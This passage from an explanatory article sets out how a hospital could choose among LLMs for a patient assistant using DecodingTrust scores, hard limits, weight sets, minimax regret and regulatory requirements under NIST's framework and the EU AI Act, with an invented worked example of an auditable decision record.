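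A limit is appropriate for a failure that no improvement elsewhere could make up for. The evaluator can ask the panel whether any gain in fairness or usefulness would make a given rate of privacy leaks acceptable. If someone can describe such a gain, privacy at that level is a trade-off and should get a weight instead of a limit. Without this test, people tend to set limits on everything they care about, and those limits end up determining which system is chosen.

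The number should come from the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the hospital expects 10,000 conversations a month that contain personal data and will tolerate at most 50 leaks, a rate of 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit, the hospital would have to run about 600 realistic test conversations with no leaks. Llama-2's benchmark score of 97.4 for privacy does not show that it meets the limit, because the benchmark measures something else.

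If every model fails, the hospital should restrict the use, add safeguards and test again, or deploy none, rather than lower the limit until one passes. It should set the limits, like the weights, before anyone sees the scores, because a small change can rule a model out. Raising the minimum on machine ethics from 40 to 41, for example, removes Llama-2, which scores 40.6.

### What official frameworks require

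Neither of the two best-known frameworks for AI risk specifies which rule an evaluator should use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations openly resolve, with good reasons, any conflicts between the qualities that make AI trustworthy. It also recommends that they set their own risk tolerance, consider alternatives that do not use AI, and document the risk that remains after safeguards (residual risk). It does not specify how much risk is tolerable.

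Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems, which include those that triage emergency patients, to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Providers must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and their technical documentation must explain any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028.

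The requirement to judge each hazard separately matters because a system with a high weighted score could still pose an unacceptable risk on one criterion. Hard limits fit this requirement well. But the Act does not set a numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk or prescribe weights, so a provider could use any of the rules in this section to choose among systems that pass. These duties fall mainly on the provider. A hospital that buys a system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring use, and a general assistant for patients may not count as high-risk.

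### A procedure that a reviewer can audit

Chisholm and colleagues argue that weighted models are auditable because anyone can examine each step. That is true only if the record includes the reasons and the order of events as well as the numbers. The following example uses the DecodingTrust scores and a hospital panel's judgments, which are invented.

**1. The panel sets the limits.** It requires scores of at least 35 on toxicity, 60 on privacy and 35 on machine ethics, and records the harm each limit is meant to prevent. To allow for sampling error, a model must clear each limit by two standard errors, which would be about three points if each score came from 1,000 independent prompts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Falcon pass. The other four fail on toxicity, machine ethics or both.

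**2. The panel writes down the weight set.** The panel agrees that no criterion should get more than 30% of the weight. It records who disagreed and why, leaving out names if that makes people more candid. It dates and stores the record before anyone opens the score table, to show that nobody invented a weighting afterwards to suit a model.

**3. List the E-admissible models.** GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 each come first under at least one permitted weighting, and the record gives one such weighting for each. Falcon is not on the list because Llama-2 beats it under every permitted weighting. The smallest gap between those two is a quarter of a point, so a reviewer should check whether Falcon returns to the list later.

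**4. Calculate regret and the worst case.** Minimax regret favours Llama-2 and the worst-case rule favours GPT-3.5, as before. Llama-2's maximum regret is well above the 10-point tolerance the panel had set, so the panel needs to narrow the weight set.

**5. Asking the most useful question.** The most useful of the three questions compared earlier is whether machine ethics and adversarial demonstrations together deserve at least as much weight as toxicity and privacy together. The panel, which still has not seen the scores, says no, because the assistant will handle personal data every day but will rarely have to judge right and wrong.

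| Model | Maximum regret before | After | Lowest weighted score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama-2 | 23.0 | 8.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |

Llama-2's regret is now within the tolerance. GPT-3.5 is still the best choice under the worst-case rule, but by less than half a point, which is well within sampling error. The smallest gap between Llama-2 and Falcon has grown to 5.6 points, so Falcon is still excluded. All three remaining models are still E-admissible, so the panel's answer has not proved that Llama-2 is best.

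**6. Compare the leader with not deploying.** Llama-2's lowest weighted score is 59.1, so if it is fully useful, it beats "deploy none" under every permitted weighting as long as benefit gets more than about 29% of the total weight. If benefit gets less than about 3%, "deploy none" always wins. The panel says benefit deserves about a third, because many patients currently wait days for an answer.

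**7. Record the reason.** The hospital might write: "We chose Llama-2 because it met our limits and scored within 8.4 points of the best model under every set of priorities we accepted. GPT-3.5 could have fallen short by as much as 25.9 points. Llama-2 is much weaker at recognising wrongdoing, so staff will handle any conversation about harm to the patient or others." The hospital must test the assistant with this restriction in place, including how often it fails to pass such conversations to staff.

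A patient harmed by bad ethical advice could still object that GPT-3.5 scored more than twice as high on machine ethics. The hospital can show what it gained, why the panel accepted the tradeoff and what it did to limit the danger. The patient may reasonably disagree with that judgment, but can see who made it and why.

**8. Say when to reopen the decision.** The hospital should look again if:

- a limit is breached in use, or the supplier changes the model
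- a new model could raise Llama-2's maximum regret above 10 points
- usage logs contradict the panel's reason for its answer in step 5.

The record also needs a fixed review date, because warning signs can take years to become conclusive. Juhaeri and colleagues note that concerns about sibutramine's effects on the heart arose in 2002 and that the SCOUT trial began in January 2003. The trial's results appeared, and the drug left the European market, about seven years later. A hospital can usually test an AI model much faster, but only if someone is responsible for doing so.
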